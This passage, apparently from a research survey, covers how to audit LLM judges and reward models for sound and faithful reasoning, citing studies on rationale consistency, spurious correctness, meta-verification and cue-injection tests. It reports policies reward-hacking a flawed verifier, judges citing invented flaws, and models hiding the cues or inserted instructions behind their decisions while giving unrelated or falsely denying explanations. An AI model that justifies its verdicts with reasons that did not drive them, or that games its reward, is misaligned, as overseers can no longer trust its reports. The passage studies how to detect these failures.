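There is little evidence that these findings improve later training. Shi and colleagues used their features to remove 4% of the preference data, which raised the safety accuracy of new reward models from 92.3% to 94.2% and from 94.9% to 96.5%, but they did not train a policy with those models. An auditor can also edit a reward model by removing an unwanted direction from *w*, and *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a method that adjusts how much of it to remove. Nadaf lists as an open question whether a policy will stop becoming verbose if it is trained on scores from a reward model that no longer favours verbosity in an audit. Answering this would require training several policies on the original model's scores and several on the edited model's, then comparing the length and quality of their answers.

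## Are the verifier's stated reasons correct?

A generative reward model writes out its reasons, so an auditor can check them without access to the model's weights. Checking only the verdict isn't enough, because a judge that picks one of two responses will often be right even when its reasons are wrong.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, built on the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100". Response A was four slogans with hashtags, and response B was three labelled options with emojis. Human experts preferred B, as did OpenAI's o3-mini and o3.

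| Point made by the experts | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the name "Tips" | Missed | Found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | Missed | Missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | Missed | Found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Found |

The reasons o3-mini gave for preferring response B included its emojis, its clear labels and a heading that labeled its advertisements as under 100 characters. The model did not check whether they were. A policy trained on such judgments could learn to add the same heading to text of any length.

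The experts' list is also open to dispute. The user didn't say whether the limit was in characters or words, and A's four slogans total only about 65 words. A judge that read the limit as 100 words would have a defensible reason for missing one of the four points on the list.

Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean a right verdict with wrong reasons. The term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue different goals later, and their experiments don't test for that.

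### Counting the experts' reasons that a judge finds

To measure the problem, Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences in which the annotators also explained their choices. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, keeping concrete criticisms, dropping vague remarks and merging duplicates. The team checked 93 of these splits by hand. The resulting benchmark has 1,000 comparisons, each with three to seven points, divided equally between code, science, general and multilingual questions.

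A judge being tested lists five reasons and then gives its verdict. A second language model scores how fully each reason *j* expresses each expert point *i*, from 0 to 1, and gives 0 to vague statements such as "B is more detailed". Each reason can count towards only one point, and each point can receive credit from only one reason. The judge's rationale consistency over *N* comparisons is

$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_k}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij},$$

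where *n*ₖ is the number of expert points in comparison *k*, *s*ᵢⱼ is the match score and π is a one-to-one pairing of points with reasons.

Suppose the experts made four points. The judge's first reason matches point 1 fully (1.0) and point 2 halfway (0.5), its second matches only point 1, fairly well (0.75), and its other reasons match none of the points. The best pairing matches the first reason with point 2 and the second with point 1, for a total of 1.25 out of 4, or a consistency of 0.31. If one reason could count twice, the first would score 1.5 by itself, and judges could score well with a single broad complaint.

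This measure is a form of recall, so a judge's score drops when it misses points the experts made, but not when it gives false reasons. A judge that gives three correct reasons and two invented ones can score as high as one whose two extra reasons are harmless.

The best of the 19 models Wang and colleagues tested scored only about 0.4. Although o3-mini and o3 chose the preferred response about equally often, o3-mini scored almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash also scored well below Gemini 3 Pro despite similar accuracy.

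Some of a judge's reasons may be valid points that the experts didn't mention, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of them are wrong. Estimating how much judges could improve would require scoring a second group of experts, who would also miss some of the first group's points. Replacing the model that scores the matches hardly changed the results (*R*² = 0.983), but both models could still differ from people about what counts as a match.

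### Training a judge on its reasons

Wang and colleagues then trained judges with a reward that depends on both the verdict and the reasons. The reward is zero if the verdict is wrong. Otherwise it is the average precision of the list of reasons,

$$AP = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} P@k \cdot I(k),$$

where *n* is the number of expert points, *I*(*k*) is 1 if the *k*-th reason matches one of them, and *P*@*k* is the share of the first *k* reasons that match. With four expert points, a judge whose first and third reasons match gets (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If its fourth and fifth reasons match instead, it gets (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16. Unlike the benchmark score, this reward falls when a judge puts irrelevant or false reasons first.

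The table compares rationale consistency after this training and after training that rewards only the verdict. The second benchmark has 207 creative-writing comparisons annotated by other people.

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Reward for the verdict | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Rewarding only the verdict made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, that share fell to 0.05%. The judge was about equally accurate on the training data under both rewards, so a developer who watched only accuracy during training would have missed the difference.

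The gain over the untrained judge is only 1.4 points on creative writing, compared with 12 on HelpSteer3, so the judge may have partly learned the kind of criticism that HelpSteer3's annotators like to make. But its verdicts also improved on other benchmarks. For the larger of two judges, accuracy on JudgeBench was 82.0% with the combined reward and 75.7% with the verdict reward. On RM-Bench, it was 87.1% with the combined reward and 84.9% with the verdict reward.

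Wang and colleagues also trained a policy with each version of this judge. On Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of user requests, the policy trained with the combined-reward judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, and the other scored 62.0%. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

### Two verifiers with the same accuracy

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, looked for the same failure in existing verifiers and trained policies on two of them. They define spurious correctness as

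$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\text{correct verdicts with reasons that don't match the reference}}{\text{all correct verdicts}}.$$

A language model identifies the decisive factors in a reference rationale, then checks whether the verifier named them. It gives a pass or a fail, and wrong verdicts don't count. An S-Corr of 40% therefore can't be compared directly with a rationale consistency of 40%.

The two verifiers were RRM-32B, a specialised generative reward model, and Qwen3-14B, a smaller general model. They were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks.

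| Benchmark | Accuracy: RRM-32B | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B | S-Corr: RRM-32B | S-Corr: Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE, preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Out of 1,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons, RRM-32B would reach the right verdict with matching reasons about 306 times and Qwen3-14B about 445 times.

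Lai and colleagues trained two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter policy, one with Qwen3-14B as the verifier and the other with RRM-32B. The verifier compared each of the policy's responses with a reference response written by another model, and the policy earned +1 if the verifier preferred its response and −1 otherwise. Rewards rose steadily for both policies. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B also kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction following and conversation, but the one trained with RRM-32B got worse. Both runs penalised responses much longer than the reference, so a simple preference for length is unlikely to explain the decline.

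This is a clear case of reward hacking that accuracy on three benchmarks would not have predicted. The verifiers also differ in size and training, so it doesn't prove that bad reasons were the cause. Lai and colleagues' second experiment is better controlled. They trained two judges to give correct verdicts and two more to give correct verdicts with matching reasons. They then used all four, and the untrained judges, to train policies. The untrained policy's average score was 53.9.

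| Verifier | S-Corr on HelpSteer3 | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for verdicts | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdicts | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 29.2% | 61.7 |

At both sizes, the verifier rewarded for its reasons trained the best policy. But the relationship between S-Corr and policy performance isn't perfect, since rewarding the larger verifier for verdicts alone raised its S-Corr by nearly 7 points without lowering the policy's average score. The gains from rewarding reasons were also uneven. With the smaller verifier, the policy scored 26.9 on instruction following when the verifier was rewarded for its reasons and 30.3 when it was rewarded only for verdicts.

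Lai and colleagues calculated correlations across these six verifiers and RRM-32B. On HelpSteer3, the policy's average score had a correlation of only 0.37 with the verifier's accuracy, but 0.95 with the share of comparisons in which the verifier's verdict and reasons were both right.

Much of this contrast comes from RRM-32B. Without it, the published figures for the other six verifiers give a correlation of about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure. On the other two benchmarks, the correlation for accuracy rises from 0.38 and 0.22 to about 0.65, and the correlation for the stricter measure is 0.81 and 0.92. The stricter measure, which checks the reasons, still has the higher correlation on every benchmark, but six verifiers from one model family are too few to establish by how much. The strongest argument for checking the reasons is that it would have flagged RRM-32B.

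### One model in three roles

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales for these tests and judged whether each verifier's reasons matched them. It was also one of the models tested, and it had the lowest (best) S-Corr on all three benchmarks, with 5.6% on HelpSteer3, 1.7% on RewardBench 2 and 1.6% on PPE. GPT-5 with reasoning had 11.7%, 3.4% and 6.9%. Gemini would tend to mention the points it had written into the references, so its lead doesn't establish that its reasons are better.

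On HelpSteer3, Gemini was told to combine three human annotators' comments into one rationale. The other two benchmarks supply only a label, so Lai and colleagues told Gemini which response had won and asked it to explain why. If it found no important difference, it was to explain how minor ones, such as tone or formatting, justified the label. As a judge on PPE, Gemini agreed with the human label only 62.7% of the time, so for more than a third of those pairs it probably wrote a reference rationale defending a choice it would not have made. A verifier that fails to match such a rationale may still have good reasons.

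Lai and colleagues compared Gemini with people on 53 HelpSteer3 cases in which Qwen3-14B had given the right verdict. Measured against the human decisions, Gemini's decisions about whether the reasons matched had an F1 score of 0.904 (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). If 60% of those cases matched, as an S-Corr of 40% implies, a judge that called every case a match would score 0.75. Gemini did clearly better, though the margin of error is wide with only 53 cases.

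The comparison covers only the matching step, because the people saw the same Gemini-written references and weren't checking whether those were right or complete. None of the 53 rationales came from Gemini, so the study can't show whether Gemini grades its own rationales more leniently.

This matters less for the comparison between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, since Gemini wrote neither model's rationales. It matters more for Lai and colleagues' verifiers, which were trained on Gemini's references and then tested against more of them. Some of their improvement in S-Corr may be imitation. The improvement in the policies is more independent evidence that the training helped.

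Lai and colleagues accept that one preference can have several valid explanations, but they argue that the reasons for most preferences must be fairly objective because strong models rarely fail the test. The low failure rates of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 support this, since neither model wrote the references. However, language models also share errors, so agreement among them doesn't prove that a reason is right.

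An auditor can avoid the circularity by having two groups of experts write reasons for the same comparisons, without a model's help, before they see the verifier's rationale. The level of agreement between the groups would show how closely a good verifier could be expected to match them. With 100 correct verdicts, an S-Corr of 40% has a 95% interval of about ±10 percentage points, which is narrow enough to distinguish a verifier like Qwen3-14B from one like RRM-32B.

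### Checking reasons without a reference rationale

Comparing rationales with a reference can penalize correct ones that differ from it and miss false claims in those that resemble it. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore propose DeCert, which checks a rationale against the two responses and produces three scores between 0 and 1.

Soundness measures whether a rationale's claims are true and its inferences valid. DeCert breaks the rationale into claims, checks each one against the responses, and checks whether each conclusion follows from the claims it rests on. A conclusion can't score higher than its weakest premise. If a judge claims that B contains an error and validly infers that A is more accurate, but the claim about B has a validity of 0.2, the conclusion gets at most 0.2.

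Coverage measures whether the rationale addresses the important differences between the responses. GPT-4o-mini reads the question and both responses, but not the rationale or verdict, and lists up to six issues that should affect the choice. DeCert matches these issues one-to-one with the judge's claims, weights them by importance, and gives little credit for claims that failed the soundness check.

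Decision support measures whether the established claims are enough to justify the verdict. Each criterion *k*, such as correctness or clarity, has a weight ω, and the weights add up to 1. The rationale limits the comparison on that criterion to an interval from *L* to *U*, where 1 means that A is better and −1 that B is better. If the rationale establishes nothing about a criterion, the interval stays at −1 to 1. With *v* = 1 for a verdict in favour of A and −1 for B, the worst case for the verdict is

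$$B = \sum_k \omega_k \min(vL_k,\; vU_k),$$

and the score is (1 + *B*)/2. For science questions, correctness has a weight of 0.40, instruction following 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. Suppose a judge prefers A and establishes only that A is more correct. In the worst case B wins on everything else, which gives 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 and a score of 0.40. If the judge also establishes that A follows the instructions better, the worst case is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 and the score is 0.65. The verdict now holds whatever the truth about completeness and clarity.

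The overall quality is the geometric mean of the three scores, so a rationale with a zero on any of them gets zero overall.

In one example from Sun and colleagues, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A correctly answers 6.62 hours. Response B makes a conversion error and answers about five minutes. Two sampled judgments both rank A above B. One identifies the conversion error. The other calls B's answer factually correct but ranks A higher for using the standard rounded speed of light.

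| Score | Finds the error | Calls the wrong answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 0.944 | 0.232 |
| Coverage | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Decision support | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Overall | 0.981 | 0.488 |

Sun and colleagues tested the scores more generally by planting flaws in 2,000 judgments and counting how often each score fell by more than 0.05.

| Planted flaw | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Overall |
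|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
| Key reasons removed | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
| Verdict reversed | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

Each score mostly detects the flaw it was designed for, which supports keeping all three. But the overall score also fell in 16.5% of cases where the team added a true advantage of the losing response, and in 20.5% of cases where they added true but irrelevant details. Using the overall score as a reward could therefore discourage a judge from acknowledging the losing response's strengths.

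Omissions are the hardest flaw to detect, partly because the coverage score depends on GPT-4o-mini's list of issues. Measured against human annotations of 500 comparisons, that list had a recall of 0.293 and a precision of 0.317. The larger GPT-4o had almost the same recall. A judge can therefore get a coverage score of 1 even when both it and GPT-4o-mini missed the decisive error. Although DeCert doesn't use reference rationales, it relies on this list as a kind of reference, and the list is weak.

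Sun and colleagues used the scores to train judges on pairs of judgments, one better than the other. When some of the eight judgments sampled for a comparison were wrong, they always ranked a correct verdict above a wrong one. When all eight were right, they paired the highest-scoring rationale with the lowest-scoring one if the scores differed by more than 0.25. About 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs were of this second kind, which are unusable when training on verdicts alone because both verdicts are correct.

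Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RM-Bench was 76.2% with DeCert and 73.5% with training on verdicts from the same source data. On JudgeBench, where a pair counted as correct only if the verdict was right in both orders of the responses, its accuracy was 52.0% with DeCert and 48.3% with verdict training, a difference of about 13 of the 350 pairs. Llama-3.1-8B improved by similar amounts on both benchmarks.

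Sun and colleagues also tested the quality of one judge's reasons more directly, by comparing them with the expert points from Wang and colleagues' benchmark, which DeCert had not used in training. Training with DeCert raised the judge's average precision from 0.206 to 0.262, but only to 0.221 when they left out the training pairs in which both verdicts were right. Some of that difference could come from the number of training pairs. Still, the improvement appeared on a measure based on human reasons, so the judge had learned more than how to satisfy DeCert's own checks. Sun and colleagues did not train a policy with any of these judges, so whether DeCert makes a better reward remains untested.

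### Penalising invented flaws in proofs

Mathematical proofs allow a stricter check of a verifier's reasons. If the stated reason is that step 3 divides by zero, a mathematician can check whether it does.

Shao and colleagues first trained DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier to match experts' grades of 0, 0.5 or 1. For a predicted grade *s*′ and an expert grade *s*, the reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*| if the output had the right format. If experts had given a proof 0 because of a gap in its last step, the verifier could earn full reward by giving it 0 for an imaginary error in the first step. This weakness, mentioned in the first section, exists only for flawed proofs, because a correct proof has no flaws for the verifier to report.

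Their solution, meta-verification, is to grade the verifier's analysis as well. Experts rated a set of analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict the ratings. An analysis gets 0 if all the flaws it reports are invalid, 0.5 if only some are valid, and 1 if all are valid and the grade fits them. The verifier's new reward is the old one multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating. The table shows the result for a proof that experts graded 0, assuming that the meta-verifier applies its rules correctly.

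| Verifier's analysis | Reward for the grade | Rating of the analysis | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 0, a real fatal error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grade 0, one real and one invented error | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Grade 0, only invented errors | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grade 1, no errors reported | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, an analysis that overlooks an obvious error still gets a rating of 1 because the meta-verifier is instructed to judge only the flaws that an analysis reports. Only the expert grade brings the reward down to zero. Meta-verification therefore has the opposite weakness to Wang and colleagues' consistency measure, which counts missed reasons and ignores invented ones.

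With the new reward, the average rating of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its grades stayed the same. However, those ratings came from the meta-verifier, which had also supplied the training reward. We would expect the ratings to rise whether the verifier had stopped inventing flaws or had learned to report flaws that the meta-verifier wrongly accepts. To tell which happened, experts would need to rate a sample of analyses from before and after the training.

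### Labelling new proofs automatically

Expert grades also became a bottleneck. As the model that writes the proofs improved, its errors became subtler and took experts longer to find. Checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, so Shao and colleagues automated the grading as follows:

1. The verifier analyses each proof *n* times.
2. For every analysis that reports a flaw, the model makes *m* meta-verifications, and the analysis counts as valid if a majority confirm it.
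3. If at least *k* of the analyses with the lowest grade are valid, the proof gets that grade.
4. If no analysis finds a valid flaw, the proof gets a 1.
5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to experts.

Repeating the analysis helps catch flaws that the verifier detects only occasionally. If it has a 10% chance of detecting a flaw in any one analysis, the chance that 64 independent analyses all miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. But if the verifier can't detect a certain kind of error, more analyses don't help. The proof gets the label 1, which trains the next verifier to treat such proofs as correct.

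This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that checks found good agreement with experts, but they give no figures. The most useful figure would be how often experts find an error in a proof that the procedure labelled 1, because meta-verification checks only the flaws reported in the analyses, so it can't reveal an error that none of them mentions.

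Experts graded the finished system's proofs for three competitions and judged 5 of 6 problems fully solved at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 4 of 6 at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 of 12 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, where the system scored 118 out of 120. The system had generated many candidate proofs, revised them using the reported flaws, and selected those with the highest verification scores. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 verification attempts.

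This is strong evidence that the verifier helps find correct proofs, and it doesn't depend on the meta-verifier's judgments. It is weaker evidence that the verifier's stated reasons are correct, because the experts graded the proofs rather than the verifier's analyses, and the verifier could have rejected many other candidate proofs for flaws they didn't have. Shao and colleagues report that on the unsolved problems the system typically identified the real issues in its own proofs, but they don't say how often.

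### Good reasons that may not have mattered

A judge can give good reasons that don't support its verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge for its reasons alone, it learned to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons. DeCert's decision-support score would detect such a mismatch.

A mismatch between a judge's stated reasons and the actual basis for its verdict is harder to detect when the stated reasons support the verdict. Suppose a judge always chooses the longer response and then generates arguments for that choice. Whenever the longer response is better, those arguments can be true, important and sufficient, and the rationale would score well on every measure in this section.

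Sun and colleagues came closest to testing this. They edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then checked whether the judge's rationale changed accordingly. Llama-3.1-8B's rationale did so in 88.9% of cases after training with DeCert, compared with 64.5% before. The rationale therefore usually reflects what the responses contain, but the judge that prefers length could also pass this test by writing new arguments for the same choice. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish whether the rationales reflect how the model decides. Establishing that requires changing the reasons themselves and checking whether the verdict changes with them.

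## Are the stated reasons the ones that produced the score?

A rationale is sound if its claims are true and justify the verdict, and faithful if it describes what caused the verdict, whether or not that was a good reason. A judge comparing two responses can therefore give a rationale that is unsound, unfaithful or both.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Rejects a proof because step 3 divides by zero, gives that reason, and would accept a corrected version | Prefers a response for its length, but writes that it covers a case the other response omits, which is true |
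| Unsound | Prefers a response for its citations and says so, although the citations are fake | Prefers a response for its length, but writes that the other contains an error, which it doesn't |

*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) reports real examples of faithful but unsound rationales, in which judges openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones. An auditor who reads such a rationale can spot the problem immediately.

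The hardest case, raised at the end of the previous section, is a sound rationale attached to a verdict driven by length. Suppose response A is longer than B and also handles an empty list, which B doesn't. A judge picks A for its length but writes that A wins because it handles the empty list. It would have picked A even if A had failed on the empty list, and later in training it will pick padded answers over better short ones.

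A plausible rationale from an LLM judge isn't evidence of what produced its verdict, as *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues. Early work treated written reasons as a strength of these judges, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) listed explainability as one of their two key benefits, along with scalability. To find out what produced a verdict, an auditor has to change something and see what happens to the verdict.

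### Adding an irrelevant cue

Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that cues in a prompt could sway a language model's answers without appearing in its written reasoning. The same test works for a judge that compares two responses:

1. Attach a label that shouldn't matter, such as "written by a human expert", to response 1, and record the verdict and rationale.
2. Move the label to response 2, change nothing else, and repeat the judgment.
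3. Keep the pairs where the verdict flips. Separate those in which the judge chose the labelled response both times from those in which it chose the unlabelled response both times.
4. Count the flips in which a rationale gives the label as a reason.

Some verdicts flip by chance, because the judge samples its output or because the responses are so close that any change to the prompt can tip the balance. Assume that chance flips are equally likely in both directions and that the label never puts the judge off. The number of flips against the label then estimates how many of the flips towards it were also chance. With *n*₊ flips towards the label and *n*₋ against it, of which *m*₊ and *m*₋ come with a mention of the label, the corrected rate is

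$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{m_+ - m_-}{n_+ - n_-}.$$

The table applies this to two invented audits of 1,000 pairs each.

| | Strong cue | Weak cue |
|---|---|---|
| Flips towards the label (with a mention) | 160 (24) | 60 (11) |
| Flips against the label (with a mention) | 40 (2) | 40 (1) |
| Flips caused by the label, estimated | 120 | 20 |
| Mentions as a share of all flips | 13% | 12% |
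| Corrected acknowledgement rate | 18% | 50% |

The uncorrected rates are almost the same, but the second judge may have mentioned the label in half of the cases where it mattered. After correction, the second audit's 95% margin is about ±50 percentage points, compared with ±8 for the first, so the auditor would need many more pairs or a stronger cue to establish much.

### Cue tests on judges

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash this way, using 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. When the first factual answer was labelled as written in 2025 and the second in 1950, GPT-4o chose the first in 72 of 100 pairs. With the dates swapped, it chose the first in 42. Labels naming an expert, a human or a language model as the author also shifted verdicts, but none of the rationales mentioned a label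 of either kind.

The paper defines its measure as the share of verdicts that flip, but the published 30% is a net figure, the difference between 72 and 42. Anywhere from 30 to 86 verdicts could have flipped. The net figure is more useful here because chance flips in opposite directions cancel out. With no mentions, the correction for chance can't change the acknowledgement rate.

A larger follow-up, by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, covered six judges and six kinds of label. Some of the results were:

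| Judge | Label | Task | Net shift in verdicts | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's education | Stories | 74 points | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Factual answers | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's ethnicity | Factual answers | −3 points | 46% |

In the last row, the judge often mentioned a label that had almost no net effect on its verdicts. The study counts mentions over all rationales, including those for verdicts that the label didn't change, so Qwen's 57% for dates may differ from its rate among the verdicts that the date did change. The zeros are easier to interpret, because a judge that never mentioned the label can't have mentioned it in the verdicts that the label changed.

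Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from these studies about current verifiers. Both studies asked for the verdict before a brief explanation, so the stated reasons couldn't have influenced the verdict. A date can also be relevant, because a 2025 answer to a scientific question may well be more reliable than one from 1950. A verifier could sensibly prefer the newer answer for that reason, but leaving the date out of its explanation would still be unfaithful.

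Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, avoided both the fixed list of labels and the problem with counting. A language model proposed features that might affect decisions, and the team tested each feature on pairs of inputs, checking whether the reasoning mentioned it only in pairs where the decision flipped. They examined the written reasoning of seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. These accept-or-reject decisions about a text resemble judgments of other models' outputs.

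In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when they belonged to a minority religion. For one applicant, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version of the application and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed between versions.

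That low rate needs the correction above. The reported effect and significance level, over 2,500 applications, imply about 350 flips, of which only about 90 are the net effect of religion. About 44 flips came with a mention of religion. If all 44 were among the 90, the acknowledgement rate would be close to 50%, but if they were spread evenly over both directions, it would be about 12%. The bias is well established, but how often it goes unmentioned is less certain.

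Deciding what counts as a mention is also difficult. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to label mentions, and its labels matched human ones in 84% of 100 test cases. They counted a feature as mentioned even when the model said it was not a factor. Grok 4.1 Fast often made such statements, for instance calling demographics "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the feature did affect the decision, such a statement is a false denial, and an auditor should count it separately from an admission.

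### Rationales that change with the labels

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked at whether explanations stay the same when only the labels change. They used five open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters and a new collection of 1,000 summaries. In most experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so neither deserved to win. The judges saw each pair in five conditions:

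- without labels
- with labels saying which summary came from a language model and which from an older method
- with those labels swapped
- with an official-looking but uninformative badge
- with swapped labels, followed by a correction

After the correction, the judges changed their verdicts in 76–85% of cases. Tapwal and colleagues also tried a protocol in which the judges first wrote notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations as evidence. The judges couldn't edit these notes afterwards and had to base their scores and verdicts on them alone. With this protocol, they changed only 5–22% of their verdicts.

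Ties may explain much of this apparently large improvement in faithfulness. Without labels, the ordinary judges almost never called the paraphrases equal, while judges using locked notes did so in 82–94% of cases, which left them no preference to revise. The correction may also have prompted the ordinary judges to reconsider, and either verdict was acceptable for two equally good summaries.

Tapwal and colleagues report that explanations changed substantially even when the verdict stayed the same, with an average distance between the two explanations of about 0.75–0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, this implies a cosine similarity of about −0.5 to −0.6, which is implausible for two texts about the same summaries. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, a measure the paper also defines. They give no confidence intervals, and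 they describe stability under irrelevant cues as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations.

Their test with padding is closer to the length problem. They added redundant text to one summary, which shifted 4–11% of the ordinary judges' verdicts towards it. In 30–55% of cases, the explanation's language matched the cue. A judge might, for example, praise the padded summary as more detailed. Such a remark falls between clearly admitting the cue's influence and not mentioning it, so the auditor needs to decide how to classify it before counting. If the extra text contains no new information, the remark is also false, which makes the rationale unsound.

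### Editing the rationale

When a judge writes its rationale before its verdict, an auditor can edit the rationale and let the judge continue from the edited text.

| Change | Result if the verdict depends on the rationale |
|---|---|
| Cut the rationale off after each sentence and request a verdict | Confidence changes when the decisive point appears |
| Reverse a decisive claim, such as "B omits the empty list" | The verdict weakens or flips |
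| Replace the rationale with one for the other response | The verdict flips |
| Reword it without changing the meaning | No change |

The last row controls for chance. If rewording flips 5% of verdicts and reversing the decisive claim flips 45%, the claim accounts for about 40 of those 45 percentage points. A verdict that doesn't change needs more investigation, because the claim may have contributed to it alongside other good reasons that still hold.

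Lanham and colleagues (2023) introduced tests of this kind for language models' reasoning and found that models sometimes ignored their reasoning when answering. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each request, the models almost always named a certain item, such as Einstein. The researchers inserted a one-sentence instruction at the start of the hidden reasoning to leave that item out, with a reason that was either extreme (hatred of humans) or plausible (pseudoscientific groups misusing Einstein's name).

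They afterwards asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item. The table shows how often each model still named the item and how often it disclosed the inserted reason.

| Model | Extreme: still named | Extreme: disclosed | Plausible: still named | Plausible: disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

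Without the insertion, every model named the item more than 99% of the time, so the text inserted in the reasoning affected the answer. The explanations given afterwards usually omitted that text and gave an unrelated reason, such as covering a range of fields. A judge's hidden reasoning can therefore differ from the explanation it gives a user, and an auditor should test each separately.

The disclosure rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low. Hao and colleagues write that they asked the follow-up question after all 30,000 altered answers, which would include those in which the model still named the item. If every disclosure came from an answer that did change, counting only those answers would raise the rate for plausible reasons from 35% to 63%. The rate for extreme reasons would rise only from 5% to 7%, so the main finding still holds. The experiment is also better evidence about commands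 than about reasons, since each insertion explicitly said to avoid the item. A judge might follow "I must choose B" in its own rationale but ignore a subtle observation about B.

### Why reasons written first can still be rationalisation

A language model writes one token at a time, so an explanation that follows the verdict can't have caused it. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) states this formally for models that control actions. Such an explanation can still be faithful if it correctly names the cause. A rationale written before the verdict can affect it.

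However, a model may settle on a decision before it writes anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe on activations from before the reasoning began to predict whether a model would call a software tool. When they altered those activations to favour the opposite decision, the model's behaviour flipped in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The written reasoning then often justified the new decision.

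*Why2Speak* (2026) found the opposite in a model that decides whether to intervene. A probe could read the decision much better after the reasoning (AUROC 0.976) than before it, whereas a version trained to answer directly had already reached its decision at the earlier point. Neither study used judges, but both patterns seem possible in judges. When Feng and colleagues told judges to give a verdict without an explanation, weaker judges became much less consistent on difficult comparisons, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly. The weaker judges' verdicts evidently depended on writing something first.

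A model can also commit to an answer partway through its reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models often switch suddenly from tentative guesses to a stable answer, and that later steps leave that answer's probability unchanged. Stopping at the switch shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance. An auditor who edits only the end of a rationale could therefore wrongly conclude that none of the rationale affects the score.

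A verdict can follow the rationale closely and still be caused by length, because length may determine which reasons the judge writes. To detect this, an auditor can pad response A with empty text, collect a rationale for the short version and one for the padded version, and then give the judge each version with each rationale. The invented figures below are the probability that the judge prefers A.

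| | Rationale written for short A | Rationale written for padded A |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees short A | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Judge sees padded A | 0.45 | 0.75 |

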